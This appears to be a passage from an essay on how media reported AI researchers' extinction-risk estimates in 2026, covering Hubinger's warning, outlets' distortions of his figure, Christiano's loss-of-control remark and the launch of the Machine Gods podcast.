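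The number was not unusual. Geoffrey Hinton had been giving 10 to 20 percent for years, and Khan's 15 percent caused no comparable alarm. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why this warning had spread when so many others had not. Hubinger's job is probably a large part of the reason. He was responsible for making Anthropic's systems safe, he said the company had no plan for keeping superintelligence under control, and it was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. AI had also become far more capable over the previous year, which made the danger easier to imagine.

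Hubinger was more precise than Khan because he named an event (the death of all humans) and a time horizon (ten years). The next day, Axios' explainer *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lost some of that precision by changing his "more than 10 percent" to a "non-zero chance", similar to what Hassabis had been willing to say in 2024. Briefly's *Shut It Down* called Hubinger a former Anthropic employee, apparently confusing him with Coxon. Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?* was more careful and included his view that the risk from existing models was low.

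Axios pointed out that a researcher may say 10 percent to express enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent, while most people hear a risk that would ground an airline. The public reaction seems more reasonable. If researchers can't rule out a one-in-ten chance that AI will kill everyone, that is alarming even if the figure is inexact.

The same week, Christiano said he expected humanity to permanently lose control of superintelligence if anyone built it without more robust alignment, and that most people could then die. He gave no number, though he had put percentages on such outcomes in 2023. Because he stated the condition outright, his comment is harder to shorten into a misleading headline.

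### Machine Gods

Hard Fork ended about ten days after Hubinger's post. Newton said they ended it mostly because they wanted to build something of their own after years of living among start-up founders. In October he and Roose launched Machine Gods, a twice-weekly show made with the public broadcaster NPR. NPR (2026) planned to put the show on member radio stations in early 2027, which could bring the hosts listeners who would not have looked for a technology podcast.

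Newton and Roose (2026), in *Introducing Machine Gods*, call their approach "AI realism". They promise to take warnings of catastrophe seriously because they think the people issuing them "have been right about a lot of things for a long time". They also say they have always resisted being "doomer journalists", because coverage that is only panic leaves people feeling helpless. They want to offer "considered uncertainty" and insist that neither dystopia nor utopia is inevitable.

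The two announcements place them between different camps. In NPR's, Roose complained that most AI coverage was "either cheerleading or doomsaying". In the essay, the two extremes are people who doubt that language models will ever approach superintelligence and people who want to build it as fast as possible. People who expect AI to kill everyone do not appear there as an extreme.

A p(doom) question would fit this approach fairly well, since giving a probability strictly between 0 and 100 percent is one way to say that nothing is inevitable. Whether the hosts have asked anyone for a number on the new show is unconfirmed. Their second episode had suitable guests, two safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, who talked about what worried them now that they had left.
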